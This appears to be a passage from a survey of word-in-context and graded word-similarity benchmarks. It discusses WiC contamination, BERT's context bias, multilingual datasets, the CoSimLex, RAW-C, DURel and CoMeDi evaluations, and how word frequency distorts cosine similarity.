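A model might also get WiC pairs right because they were in its training data. The sentences are dictionary examples, and both WordNet and Wiktionary are free online. Wang and colleagues released the SuperGLUE test pairs without labels, limited each user to six submissions a month, and banned any use of the sense-labelled examples WiC was built from. But developers can only follow that ban if they know what is in their training data, and data taken from a large part of the web probably includes the dictionaries. The test labels are now public as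 well.

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes between models that have seen a benchmark's text and models that have seen its labels. It treats exposure to test labels as the worst case, which completely invalidates an experiment. This distinction is hard to maintain for WiC because a dictionary page groups its examples by sense, so a page with both of the sentences for "bed" also shows whether they share a sense. Hauer and Kondrak looked up this information in WordNet, guessed randomly for the pairs they couldn't find, and reached 76.1%, only 0.8 points below T5.

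WiC test items have been found in training data. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four large text collections for the test items of 82 datasets, and counted an item as contaminated if all its input fields appeared in one document. Most of the datasets weren't found, but WiC was found in The Pile, which has been used to train many open models. WiC is also among the datasets with a contamination rate of at least 5% in one of the four collections. The search covered only the inputs, not the labels, though a document that matches a WiC item may well be a dictionary page.

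Exposure to WiC during training doesn't guarantee a good score. GPT-3 was trained on a large sample of the web and still scored at chance. Goworek and Dubossarsky assumed that Llama 3's training data included WiC, but after fine-tuning, its 8-billion-parameter version scored 5 to 10 points below XLM-R, a much smaller multilingual model.

Researchers usually measure the effect of leakage by comparing a model's score on the full test set with its score on the items that don't appear in its training data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* made this comparison for a set of pronoun puzzles called Winograd schemas. It flagged 45% of them as overlapping with the training data, and GPT-3 did 2.6% worse on the rest than on the full set. A clean subset of WiC would be hard to find because all the items come from the same few dictionaries.

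Zhou and colleagues avoided the original WiC for this reason. Their fine-grained set is only a partial solution, since its sentences come from WordNet 3.1 and only the pairing is new. A model that had memorized WordNet's pages would have the same advantage. Without a sense list, their best model reached just 75.2% on this set, so memorization can't have helped much, though stronger models may have memorized more.

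### What BERT can do with the target word hidden

Even a score that owes nothing to leakage doesn't show which part of the input produced it. In *Measuring Context-Word Biases in Lexical Semantic Datasets*, Liu, McCarthy and Korhonen (2021) investigated this by taking parts of the input away. They fine-tuned BERT Base in much the same way as Wang and colleagues had, but trained and tested separate copies on four kinds of input:

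- both full sentences
- both sentences with the target word masked
- the target word alone
- nothing but masks, so that a model could learn only how common each label is

They also had people judge the full and the masked sentences. Two annotators judged each version, with 100 pairs each, 50 of them shared. For masked pairs, Liu and colleagues encouraged annotators to guess a word that would fit and then decide whether it had the same meaning in both sentences. A person who sees only the target word has to answer "same" every time, so Liu and colleagues set the human score for that condition at 50%.

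They then calculated how much of a model's success survives without the target word:

context bias = (C − L)/(F − L)

C is the accuracy with the target word masked, F the accuracy on full sentences and L the accuracy with no input. A context bias of 0.9 means that the surrounding words alone produce 90% of the accuracy gain the model gets from the full input. Replacing C with the accuracy on the target word alone gives the target word bias.

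With the target word masked, BERT scored 65% on WiC and people scored 61%. Context bias is above-chance accuracy with the target word masked divided by above-chance accuracy on full sentences. On the development pairs, BERT's context bias averaged 1.055 over three training runs, so it did slightly better when it couldn't see the target word. People relied on the target word much more. If their accuracy on full sentences is 80%, as in the original study, their context bias is (61 − 50)/(80 − 50), or about 0.37.

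WiC requires some reliance on context because both sentences contain the same word, so only the words around it can show whether its meaning differs. But people also need to know which word it is. For example, WiC labels "breed" as "different" in "Google represents a new breed of entrepreneurs" and "The breed of tulip". An annotator who saw these sentences with the word masked guessed "type" and answered "same", which is correct for "type". The same annotator switched to "different" after seeing "breed". BERT answered "different" whether the sentences contained "breed", a mask or "type".

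Liu and colleagues looked at 20 masked pairs where BERT had matched the WiC label and the annotators had not. In 11 of them, the annotators had thought of another word that fitted and changed the correct answer. When the researchers put those words into the sentences, BERT kept its original answer in 7 of the 11. They took this as a sign that BERT was judging mainly by context.

This is the most direct evidence in the study, because Liu and colleagues changed the word and checked how the model's answer responded. But there were only 11 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 89%, and they had picked cases where BERT had already reached the WiC label from context alone. The new labels also depend on the annotators' judgement. One annotator decided that "ignore" means the same in "Ignore the letter" and "The pedestrian ignored the out-of-town driver", which seems right but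 was not confirmed with a dictionary or by a second reader.

The comparison with people on masked sentences also needs care. The human score of 0.61 comes from 200 judgements and has a margin of about ±7 points, so BERT's four-point lead may be chance. BERT had also trained on thousands of labelled masked pairs, while the annotators' instructions contained two examples. Those instructions told annotators to answer "same" if they really couldn't decide, which would produce the kind of error found in all the examples Liu and colleagues print, where an annotator called a "different" pair "same".

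Liu and colleagues caution that models like BERT may be better than people at using partial input. BERT was originally trained largely to predict masked words. Given "There's a lot of trash on the [blank] of the river", it may well recover "bed" and then compare meanings much as it would if it had seen the word. A high masked score would then reflect BERT's skill at filling gaps, rather than show that it ignores the word. Liu and colleagues had no large-scale evidence about which cues BERT used.

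The bias measure can't distinguish between these explanations because it compares separately trained copies of BERT. Two copies can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and the copy that is given the target word may use it even if that doesn't raise the score. Changing a model's training can make it depend more on the word. *LANE* (2025) adds difficult pairs labeled "different" to WiC's training data by marking another word in a sentence as the target, so that a similar context no longer suggests a similar meaning.

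### WiC-style datasets in other languages

Liu and colleagues applied the same measures to three datasets that extend WiC beyond English, and the results depended heavily on how each dataset was made.

XL-WiC adds 12 languages. Its sentences come from wordnets for nine of them, including Danish, Farsi and Korean, and from Wiktionary for German, French and Italian. People averaged 80% accuracy, from 74% in German to 97% in Farsi.

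MCL-WiC covers English, Arabic, French, Russian and Chinese, and includes pairs whose two sentences are in different languages. Annotators labelled sentences from BabelNet, United Nations documents and Wikipedia, and their agreement was 0.95 for English and 0.9 for Russian.

Each item in AM2iCo pairs an English sentence with a sentence in one of 14 other languages. The dataset includes only words that have at least two Wikipedia pages, a sign that they are ambiguous. It also has adversarial items, designed to detect models that use only the context. People scored 90.6% on the dataset.

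The table gives BERT's biases on the development pairs, which are in German for XL-WiC, English for MCL-WiC, and English and Chinese for AM2iCo. Liu and colleagues' summary of these runs lists no context bias for XL-WiC.

| Dataset | Label entropy | Context bias | Target word bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC | 0.40 | 1.06 | 0.47 |
| XL-WiC | 0.21 | – | 0.90 |
| MCL-WiC | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| AM2iCo | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

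Label entropy measures how evenly the two labels are spread over the training pairs of each word. For a word with a share p of "same" pairs it is

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

and the table shows the average over words. The value is 0 if a word always has the same label and highest if it has each label half the time. In the German part of XL-WiC, a word has its more common label in 87% of its pairs on average. A model can therefore memorise which words tend to be "same" and ignore the sentences, and BERT kept 90% of its gain when it saw only the target word.

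Some German labels are odd. One pair uses the surname "Starke" for a Herr Starke in one sentence and a Frau Starke in the other, and it is labeled "different", presumably because Wiktionary lists a surname's uses for men and for women as separate senses.

AM2iCo comes closer to requiring both the word and its context. Liu and colleagues report these accuracies on the English and Chinese test pairs:

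| | Target word masked | Target word alone | Full input |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69 | 68.5 | 87.9 |
| BERT | 66 | 61 | 71 |

If the score with no input is taken to be 50, BERT's context bias is (66 − 50)/(71 − 50) = 16/21 ≈ 0.76. For people it is (69 − 50)/(87.9 − 50) = 19/37.9 ≈ 0.50. Liu and colleagues conclude that BERT is weakest at combining the word with its context, because it scores only 3 points below people on masked sentences but 16.9 points below them on full ones.

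The accuracies support that interpretation better than the ratio does. With the word masked, BERT and people differ by only three points, so nearly all of the difference in context bias comes from BERT's low score on full sentences. If BERT had scored 87.9% on full sentences and still 66% on masked ones, its context bias would have been 16/37.9 ≈ 0.42, lower than the human figure. A high context bias can therefore result from either high accuracy on masked sentences or low accuracy on full ones.

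A score can depend more on the dataset than on the model. Goworek and Dubossarsky fine-tuned XLM-R on 8,750 English pairs from MCL-WiC and XL-WiC. The model scored 89.2% on the English test pairs of MCL-WiC, which annotators labelled with high agreement, and 68.9% on those of XL-WiC, which draw their labels from WordNet, a dictionary that the original WiC also uses. A score near 70% on WiC may therefore reflect the labels as much as the model.

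Transfer between languages is just as hard to judge from one experiment. A 2024 study introduced a Hindi dataset of 12,000 pairs for 60 nouns and found almost no benefit from training on English. Goworek and Dubossarsky's English-trained XLM-R later scored 79.9% on the same dataset without any Hindi training pairs.

In *SenWiCh*, Goworek, Karlcut and colleagues (2025) built WiC-style datasets for ten languages with few such resources, including Azerbaijani, Swahili, Telugu and Urdu. Native speakers chose ambiguous words from dictionaries and sorted real sentences by sense. Rare senses took the longest to find. One Kannada word, for example, means "opinion" in 96% of its uses and "religion" in 4%, so an annotator would have to read about 25 random sentences to find one with the rarer sense. Goworek and colleagues therefore grouped the sentences by their contextual embeddings and let annotators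 pick from the groups, which cut the number to about three for this word.

XLM-R averaged 65.9% accuracy after training on the target language alone, 71.0% after training on English alone, and 72.0% after training on English and then the target language. Training on English alone gave better results than training on the target language alone for eight of the ten languages, probably because the English set was much larger. With English training only, scores ranged from 62.4% in Telugu to 82.2% in Marathi.

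These scores are less certain than the number of pairs suggests. Each sentence can appear in up to 16 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the standard error formula understates the margins of error. The Vietnamese set has only 11 words, about four of them in the test set. For several languages, XLM-R was also one of the models whose embeddings helped annotators find sentences. People assigned the final senses, but the search may have favoured uses that XLM-R already distinguished.

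## Datasets that grade similarity of meaning

WiC's yes-or-no labels can't show how similar in meaning two uses of a word are. SCWS has graded ratings, but mostly for different words in unrelated sentences. Two later datasets, CoSimLex and RAW-C, also have graded ratings but control the context more tightly. For CoSimLex, people rated how similar the same two words were in each of two passages. For RAW-C, they compared uses of one ambiguous word in nearly identical sentences. Usim and the DURel datasets have graded ratings of how similar uses of one word are in ordinary text.

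### The same two words in two passages

The word pairs in CoSimLex come from SimLex-999, an older set of similarity ratings for words without context. *SemEval-2020 Task 3* (Armendariz, Purver and colleagues, 2020) describes the finished dataset and a competition that used it. For each pair, the researchers found two three-sentence Wikipedia passages containing both words and had people rate how similar the words were in each. Because the words stay the same, subtracting one rating from the other cancels out their general similarity.

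One pair is "man" and "warrior", which people had rated 4.72 out of 10 without context. The average rating was 7.88 in a passage about brave young men and warriors who died in battle, and 3.27 in a passage about a woman warrior who preserves the "balance between man and fox".

Armendariz and colleagues were mainly interested in how context changes a word's meaning within a single sense. They follow the linguist D. A. Cruse, who called this modulation and distinguished it from selection, where context picks out one sense of a word, as when brambles cover a "bank". "Cousin" applies to men and women, but modulation makes a "pregnant cousin" female, and butter that someone pours must be liquid. WiC would label most pairs of such uses "same", so it can't test modulation.

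The "man" example may not show modulation either, because "man" in the fox passage means humankind, which WordNet lists as a separate sense. Armendariz and colleagues left the influence of polysemy on their ratings to later work, so the dataset's results don't separate the effect of polysemy from that of modulation.

Context can also change what a reader pays attention to. In a text about baking, butter resembles margarine because both are solid, while in a text about veganism, margarine may seem closer to olive oil. In a pilot study, Armendariz and colleagues found that some passages significantly affected ratings even though they didn't contain the rated words. So a change in rating may come partly from the reader's state of mind, and it is unclear whether a model's vector for the word should reflect that.

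### Finding and rating the passages

Most passages would have changed the ratings very little, so Armendariz and colleagues looked for passages likely to change them more. For each word pair, they used ELMo and BERT separately to find the passages in which the two words' vectors were most and least similar, and added four random passages. An expert then chose the two passages likely to give the greatest contrast. The expert had eight candidates in English and 16 in the other languages. This procedure may favour models like BERT, since half of the English candidates were passages where BERT or ELMo already showed a strong effect.

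On the first of two pages, people read the passage and wrote down two words it brought to mind, without knowing which pair of words they would judge. On the second page, they saw the passage again with the target words in bold and rated their similarity from 0 to 6. These ratings were later converted to a ten-point scale.

The first page was meant to make people read the whole passage. In another pilot, which put the words in bold from the start, agreement was much lower and the passages made less difference. This supports the suspicion that some SCWS raters, who also saw the words in bold, skipped the sentences. But the pilot had only 13 word pairs.

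For English, 27 Mechanical Turk workers rated each passage, and about 21 ratings remained after cleaning. For the other languages, Armendariz and colleagues recruited 12 people directly and kept about 10 ratings.

| Language | Word pairs | Agreement | Average change | Pairs with a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 340 | 0.77 | 2.16 | 61% |
| Croatian | 112 | 0.76 | 2.32 | 54% |
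| Slovene | 111 | 0.77 | 1.96 | 46% |
| Finnish | 24 | 0.81 | 1.75 | 29% |

Agreement here is the average correlation between one rater's scores and the mean of the other raters' scores. For SCWS, it was 0.52. The last column uses a significance level of 0.05. Some pairs had similar average ratings in both passages, such as "pact" and "agreement" (8.73 and 8.97), but the average for "water" and "ice" was 2.57 in one passage and 8.13 in the other.

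### Predicting the change and predicting the ratings

SemEval is a series of competitions in which teams test their systems on the same data. In one of the two CoSimLex tasks, systems had to predict how much each pair's similarity changes between its passages. If xᵢ is the predicted change for pair i and yᵢ the change in the human average, the score is

r₀ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² · Σ yᵢ²)

This is the cosine between the list of predicted changes and the list of human ones. An ordinary Pearson correlation would first subtract the mean from each list, which could hide errors of direction. Suppose the human changes for two pairs are +4 and +2, and a model predicts −1 and −3. The Pearson correlation is 1, even though the model gets both directions wrong. The formula above gives −10/√(20 · 10), or about −0.71. A model that ignores context predicts no change, so it can't score well.

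The other task was to predict the ratings themselves. Its score is the harmonic mean of the Pearson correlation P and the Spearman correlation S, 2PS/(P + S). Teams could enter different systems for the two tasks. These are some of the English results:

| Team or model | Change | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ferryman | 0.774 | 0.437 |
| MultiSem | 0.760 | 0.718 |
| LMMS | 0.754 | 0.720 |
| MineriaUNAM | 0.544 | 0.723 |
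| Multilingual BERT (baseline) | 0.713 | 0.573 |
| ELMo | 0.570 | 0.510 |

Ferryman won the English change task with a version of BERT that also received a measure of each word's importance, but came last on ratings. MineriaUNAM won on ratings and came last on change. It started from the human SimLex-999 ratings and adjusted them for context, so much of its success came from knowing how similar the words are in general. Word2vec scores well on SCWS for the same reason, so the change task is the better test of context. In the other languages, the best official scores for change and ratings were 0.740 and 0.658 in Croatian, 0.654 and 0.579 in Slovene, and 0.772 and 0.645 in Finnish.

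The organisers list human performance on the English ratings as 0.77, which is the agreement between one rater and the rest. As with SCWS, a model can score higher than this. With about 21 raters per passage, the limit for a perfect model is roughly 0.98 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

WiC's yes-or-no labels were useful training data for this graded task. *MultiSem at SemEval-2020 Task 3* (2020) describes BERT models fine-tuned on several datasets about word meaning. Fine-tuning on WiC gave the team's best result for predicting change in similarity, 0.760, compared with 0.715 without fine-tuning.

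How a team extracted vectors also made a large difference. In Croatian, the baseline took multilingual BERT's last layer, averaged the vectors for the pieces of each word and scored 0.402 on ratings. *BRUMS at SemEval-2020 Task 3* (Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe, 2020) reached 0.545 with the same model by mixing layers and using the first and last piece of each word. A low score can therefore reflect the choice of vector as much as what the model represents.

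### Controlled sentences for one ambiguous word

*RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) directly tests how close two uses of one word are, which CoSimLex does not. Trott and Bergen wrote four short sentences for each of 112 ambiguous English words (84 nouns and 28 verbs). The sentences for "bat" are "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". Each set of four forms two pairs with the same sense and four with different senses, so the whole dataset has 672 pairs. Usually only one word differs within a pair, which also makes the dataset suitable for studying individual layers and attention heads.

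Trott and Bergen took the sense distinctions from two dictionaries. They labelled 38 words as homonyms because the dictionaries gave each word's two meanings separate entries. They labelled the other 74 as polysemous because both meanings were under one entry. They dropped three more words, including "novel" (as in "best-selling novel" and "thick novel"), because neither dictionary separated the uses.

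Seventy-seven students rated how related two uses of a word were, from 0 for "totally unrelated" to 4 for "same meaning". On average, each student's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the mean of the other students' ratings. The median rating was 4 for uses with the same sense, 2 for different senses of a polysemous word, and 0 for the two meanings of a homonym.

Trott and Bergen then measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the target word's two vectors. The Spearman correlation between this distance and mean relatedness was −0.58 for BERT and −0.53 for ELMo. The correlations are negative because related uses should be close together. Both models placed uses of the same sense closer together than uses of different senses, but neither clearly separated homonyms from polysemous words.

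In Haber and Poesio's results, by contrast, BERT Large placed related senses much closer together than unrelated meanings. Trott and Bergen mention another study, using natural sentences, in which BERT distinguished homonymy from polysemy, and suggest that changing a single word may not be enough for BERT to do so. The choice of words may also matter, since Haber and Poesio's dataset covers only ten polysemous words, with close senses such as those of "newspaper", while RAW-C also includes more distant senses, as in "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere".

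### Does the sense boundary add anything to distance?

If people judged relatedness purely by a distance like BERT's, the dictionary labels should add nothing to a prediction from distances. Trott and Bergen compared how much of the variation in mean ratings different predictors explain:

| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Cosine distances from BERT and ELMo | 37% |
| Same or different sense, and homonym or polysemous word | 66% |
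| Both | 71% |

The labels explain far more than the distances. Predictions from distance alone were too low for pairs with the same sense and too high for pairs with different meanings of a homonym. Trott and Bergen take this as a sign that people use some kind of category, probably a fuzzy one, that makes uses of one sense seem closer and unrelated meanings seem further apart.

The result could also arise if readers have no categories and judge how related two uses are on a continuous scale, which BERT's distance measures with a lot of error. Pairs with the same dictionary sense would tend to be closer on the readers' scale, so the label would improve the prediction by supplying information that the noisy distance had lost. The experiment therefore shows that dictionary senses contain information about human judgements that BERT's and ELMo's distances lack, but it can't establish that readers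 store separate senses.

The labels don't fully explain the ratings either. Adding the distances raises the explained variance by five points, and each model's distance contributes significantly. The ratings also vary widely among polysemous words. The uses of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" are closely related, while the two uses of "atmosphere" are further apart, although both pairs count as different senses of a polysemous word.

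### Scales for comparing two uses

RAW-C's sentences are tightly controlled but artificial, whereas Usim, an older dataset by Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord, uses natural ones. It has ten sentences for each of 56 words, and people rated how similar the word's meaning was in pairs of those sentences, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (the same). Ten sentences make 45 possible pairs, so the ratings can show how a word's uses relate without relying on a dictionary.

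DURel is a framework for rating pairs of uses, originally developed to study how word meanings change over time. Its scale has four points, and its designers give each a linguistic interpretation. The examples compare a use of "arm" for a part of the body with other uses:

| Rating | Wording | Interpretation | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Identical | same meaning | another person's arm |
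| 3 | Closely related | variation within a sense | the arm of the Statue of Liberty |
| 2 | Distantly related | polysemy | an arm of the sea |
| 1 | Unrelated | homonymy | arms meaning weapons |

An annotator reads two passages containing the same word and chooses a rating or "cannot decide". Several annotators rate each pair, and researchers often use the median rating as the pair's label.

*XL-DURel* (Yadav and Schlechtweg, 2025) makes these ratings comparable with WiC by turning 3 and 4 into "same" and 1 and 2 into "different". The cut falls between 2 and 3 because a 3 means that the two uses vary within one sense, while a 2 means that their senses are different but related. The paper also converts WiC's labels into ratings, with "same" becoming 4 and "different" becoming 2, on the assumption that most uses of a word are at least related. Pairs of homonyms therefore get the same rating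 as pairs with related senses, because WiC labels both "different".

The cut depends on annotators using the scale as its designers interpret it. An annotator who considers the bank that lends money and the bank on the corner "closely related" will choose 3, which is converted to "same", although a dictionary may list two senses. Haber and Poesio's ratings suggest that this could happen often. Their pairs with related senses averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the DURel scale is rescaled to the same range, a 2 becomes 0.33 and a 3 becomes 0.67, so their average is closest to a 3. The comparison is loose because they used a slider with different wording.

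### Predicting the median rating and the disagreement

The 2025 CoMeDi competition used DURel ratings in Chinese, English, German, Norwegian, Russian, Spanish and Swedish (Schlechtweg, Choppa and colleagues, 2025, *CoMeDi Shared Task*). One task was to predict the median rating of each pair, and the other was to predict how much its annotators disagreed. The test words didn't appear in the training data.

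For the median task, the organisers removed every pair with a "cannot decide", a difference of more than one point between two annotators or a median that wasn't a whole number. About 15,000 test pairs remained. They scored systems with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between predictions and labels, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The version for ordered ratings penalises predicting 1 for a true 4 more heavily than predicting 3. Perfect predictions score 1, and chance predictions score about 0.

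| System | Average over languages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| deep-change (winner) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| XL-Lexeme baseline | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| GRASP | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| XLM-R baseline | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Human annotators | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Both baselines use three cut-offs to turn cosines into ratings. XL-Lexeme is a version of XLM-R fine-tuned on yes-or-no pairs like WiC's, and this training raised the average score from 0.12 to 0.58. Before fine-tuning, cosines between XLM-R's vectors predicted the graded ratings poorly. The winning team had unknowingly trained on some of the Spanish test data, but its average without Spanish was still 0.64.

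The human scores are much too high for a fair comparison, because the organisers had removed the pairs on which people disagreed. This is clearest in the Chinese data, where every pair had exactly two annotators. A one-point difference between them always gave a fractional median such as 3.5, and the organisers dropped those pairs. Only pairs with perfect agreement remained, so the human score was 1.00. Before filtering, α among the annotators was 0.60 in Chinese, and 0.63 and 0.56 in the two English datasets.

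The disagreement task kept such pairs, since disagreement may show that a use is hard to classify. The organisers measured disagreement as the average difference between two annotators' ratings, taken over all pairs of annotators. For ratings of 2, 3 and 2, the differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the disagreement is 0.67. They then computed the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured disagreement.

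The best average for predicting disagreement was only 0.23, again by deep-change. Its model, trained on individual ratings, assigned a probability to each point on the scale, and the team used the spread of those probabilities as its prediction. In English, no team scored above 0.08. *JuniperLiu at CoMeDi Shared Task* (2024) proposes treating the two tasks as estimating the mean and variance of a distribution, with different models acting as annotators. The JuniperLiu team's best official entry for disagreement, a small regression network, averaged 0.08.

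Low scores here don't necessarily mean the models are poor, because the measured disagreement they have to predict is so noisy. English pairs had only 2.3 annotators on average. If readers are equally likely to rate a pair 2 or 3, two annotators will give the same rating half the time, and the measured disagreement will be zero even though the pair is unclear. The maximum disagreement is also 3 with two annotators but 2 with three, and teams didn't know how many had rated each test pair. The organisers think this helps explain why GRASP reached 0.54 in Chinese, where the number of annotators never varied.

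### Training on graded ratings

Yadav and Schlechtweg later trained one model on DURel ratings and WiC-style pairs together. They used a ranking objective, which trains the model to give more similar vectors to pairs with higher ratings. On the median task the model scored 0.67, and the competition's winner scored 0.66. Repeated runs of the same set-up varied by 0.01 to 0.03, so this is effectively a tie, although the winner had used several models tailored to different languages.

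Yadav and Schlechtweg also tested whether graded ratings help a model answer yes-or-no questions about meaning. A model trained on DURel ratings with the ranking objective scored 0.63 on WiC-style test pairs, while one trained on the same data converted to "same" and "different" labels scored 0.57. They conclude that fine-grained ratings help a model learn the binary distinction, and that WiC can be treated as a special case of the graded task. But the second model also used a different training objective, contrastive loss, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the ratings.

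### Categories, a continuum or both

The interpretation of a model's scores depends partly on whether word meanings are separate categories, points on a continuum or some combination. Cruse argues for separate senses with sentences like "Mary likes mares better than horses", which sounds odd. Saying that Mary likes bitches better than dogs sounds fine, because "dog" has an established sense that covers only males. If context alone could narrow a meaning this way, it should also be able to make "horses" mean stallions, and the sentence about mares would sound fine too.

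If a word's meanings are distinct categories, each WiC question has a correct answer, and accuracy measures how often a model gives it, apart from labelling errors. Graded ratings still make sense for two different words, because the concepts they express can be more or less similar. But when an SCWS pair uses the same word twice in the same sense, any rating below the maximum would reflect noise or something other than sense.

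On the continuous view, a WiC label records only which side of a line a pair falls on, and lexicographers could have drawn the line elsewhere. Trott and Bergen used people's mean ratings in RAW-C to predict whether two uses of a word had the same dictionary sense, and the predictions were right for 87% of pairs. A model that reproduced human judgements perfectly would therefore get about 13% of the labels wrong. On this view, SCWS has the better format, though it has other weaknesses.

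Researchers who study how word meanings change over time face the same problem. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) criticises SemEval-2020 Task 1, the field's most influential benchmark, for treating change mainly as senses appearing, disappearing or becoming more or less common. It argues that this view is too narrow to capture gradual change.

Cruse combines the two views by allowing for both selection and modulation. Trott and Bergen (2023) also defended a combination, with distinct senses inside a continuous space of meaning. On this combined view, a model would need to separate the senses and also order uses by degree within them, but WiC tests only whether it can separate the senses.

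A high correlation with graded ratings doesn't establish that a model represents degrees of similarity. In RAW-C, the dictionary labels alone explain 66% of the variance in the ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. A model that reproduced these labels perfectly but didn't represent degrees of similarity would therefore easily outscore BERT. A better test would be to compute the correlation separately for same-sense and different-sense pairs.

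Individual ratings could also help decide between the views. A mean of 2 on RAW-C's scale can arise because everyone chose 2, which suggests that the meaning is partly shared, or because half the raters chose 0 and half chose 4, which suggests that readers disagree about which category applies. RAW-C's public data contain only combined ratings for each pair, so other researchers can't use them to check which pattern occurred. CoSimLex reports a standard deviation for each average, and for "man" and "warrior" in the fox passage it was 2.87 around a mean of 3.27. Readers disagreed a lot about that pair, but the standard deviation alone can't show whether they split into two groups.

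## How word frequency distorts cosine similarity on both datasets

If cosine depends on something besides meaning, a model can get a low threshold score on WiC or a low correlation on SCWS even when its vectors separate senses well. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022; not the Zhou team that wrote *WiC is Not WSD*) tested whether cosine depends on how often a word occurs in the model's training text. They found that BERT's vectors for common words have lower cosines than one would expect from the WiC labels and SCWS ratings.

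### Common and rare words on WiC

Zhou and colleagues ran 5,423 of the WiC training pairs through BERT Base, averaged the target word's hidden states over the last four layers, and computed the cosine similarity between the word's two uses in each pair. They estimated word frequency from counts in Wikipedia and BookCorpus, BERT's training text. They analysed "same" and "different" pairs separately so that differences in label couldn't explain any link between frequency and cosine.

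In each group they fitted a straight line that predicts cosine from the logarithm of frequency:

"same" pairs: cosine ≈ 1.008 − 0.0109 log₂(frequency)

"different" pairs: cosine ≈ 0.998 − 0.0141 log₂(frequency)

Each doubling of a word's frequency therefore lowers the expected cosine by 0.011 or 0.014. Frequency alone explains 13.6% of the variation in cosine among "same" pairs and 12.7% among "different" pairs. These R² values come from the paper's tables; its main text swaps them.

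The slopes look tiny, but some words are thousands of times more common than others. The two lines give these expected cosines:

| Occurrences in the training text | "Same" pairs | "Different" pairs |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| about 1 million | 0.79 | 0.72 |

A typical "different" pair for the rarer word has a higher cosine than a typical "same" pair for the common one. The best cut-off on the training pairs, 0.8, misclassifies both.

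Zhou and colleagues also added the number of WordNet senses to the regression, because common words tend to have more senses and this might have been the real cause of their lower cosines. They also controlled for whether the word was a noun or a verb and whether it had the same form in both sentences (unlike "carry" and "carries"). The frequency slopes hardly changed, at −0.010 and −0.013. Spelling affected the score too, since having the same form raised the cosine by about 0.05, as much as halving the word's frequency four to six times.

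The threshold classifier was right on 66% of the development pairs, much as in earlier experiments. Zhou and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by word frequency. In the most frequent group, the classifier labelled only 25% of pairs "same", while 54% have that label in WiC, so it must have got at least 29% of the group wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe WiC's labels as human judgements, although they come from dictionaries.

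### The same effect in SCWS ratings

SCWS avoids that problem because people rated the similarity of its pairs directly. Zhou and colleagues used 1,620 pairs whose target words appear in lower case, of which 214 have the same word twice and 1,406 have two different words. This time they predicted cosine similarity from the average human rating, with and without word frequency as an additional predictor.

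| Pairs | Ratings only | Ratings and frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Same word twice | 22.5% | 32.0% |
| Two different words | 30.5% | 33.6% |

Among pairs that people rated equally similar, those with more common words had lower cosines. When both words in a pair were the same, doubling the word's frequency lowered the cosine by 0.018, nearly the 0.021 drop that came with a one-point lower human rating. For pairs of different words, the effect of frequency was less than half as large.

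Zhou and colleagues tried to remove the bias by adding frequency to a formula that predicts the human ratings. Cosine alone explained 40.4% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the number of senses and whether the two words were the same raised this to 44.3%, and adding frequency as well raised it to 44.6%. They concluded that a linear correction for frequency does not solve the problem.

The correction could only have helped a little. Among the different-word pairs, which make up most of the data, frequency alone explains about 6% of the variation in cosine. If frequency is unrelated to the ratings, removing that 6% would raise the share of variation in the ratings that cosine explains from 40.4% to 0.404/0.94, or about 43%. Most of the mismatch between cosines and ratings must have other causes.

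### Why common words get lower cosines

Zhou and colleagues suspected that BERT spreads the vectors of common words more widely than those of rare words. To check, they took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing each word's ten vectors. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of frequency. For 1,253 WiC target words, frequency explained 48% of the variation in radius, the number of senses explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%, so each explained some variation that the other did not. An earlier paper, *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021), linked the size of these spheres to cosine's errors on SCWS, with correlations of up to 0.42.

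They also give a geometric argument for why a larger sphere should lower cosine, but it covers only two dimensions. Let a word's vectors lie in a disc of radius r, whose centre is a distance D from the origin. Compare them with the vector **w** of another word, whose direction just touches the edge of the disc. Seen from the origin, the disc covers an angle of

2 arcsin(r/D)

A cosine cut-off accepts only vectors within a fixed angle of **w**, which is about 18° for a cut-off of 0.95. If D is 5 and r is 1, the disc covers 23° and most of it falls within the accepted range. If r is 2, the disc covers 47° and more than half of it falls outside, although the words' meanings have not changed.

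The argument assumes that the larger disc still touches the direction of **w** and that the vectors are spread through it in the same way. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, the argument doesn't explain why cosines between two uses of the same word are lower for common words, and this is the only kind of comparison in WiC.

A simpler calculation does cover that case, in any number of dimensions. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, split the average squared length Q of a word's vectors into two parts:

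Q = ‖**μ**‖² + V

Here **μ** is the average of the word's vectors and V is their variance around it, added up over all dimensions. If **x** and **y** come from two randomly chosen occurrences, their dot product averages ‖**μ**‖². When all the vectors have about the same length, the average cosine is therefore roughly

‖**μ**‖²/Q = 1 − V/Q

Words with more spread have a lower average cosine. In BERT's sixth layer, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured a Q of 486 and a V of 81 for "winked", and a Q of 494 and a V of 254 for "once". The formula gives average cosines of about 0.83 for "winked" and 0.49 for "once".

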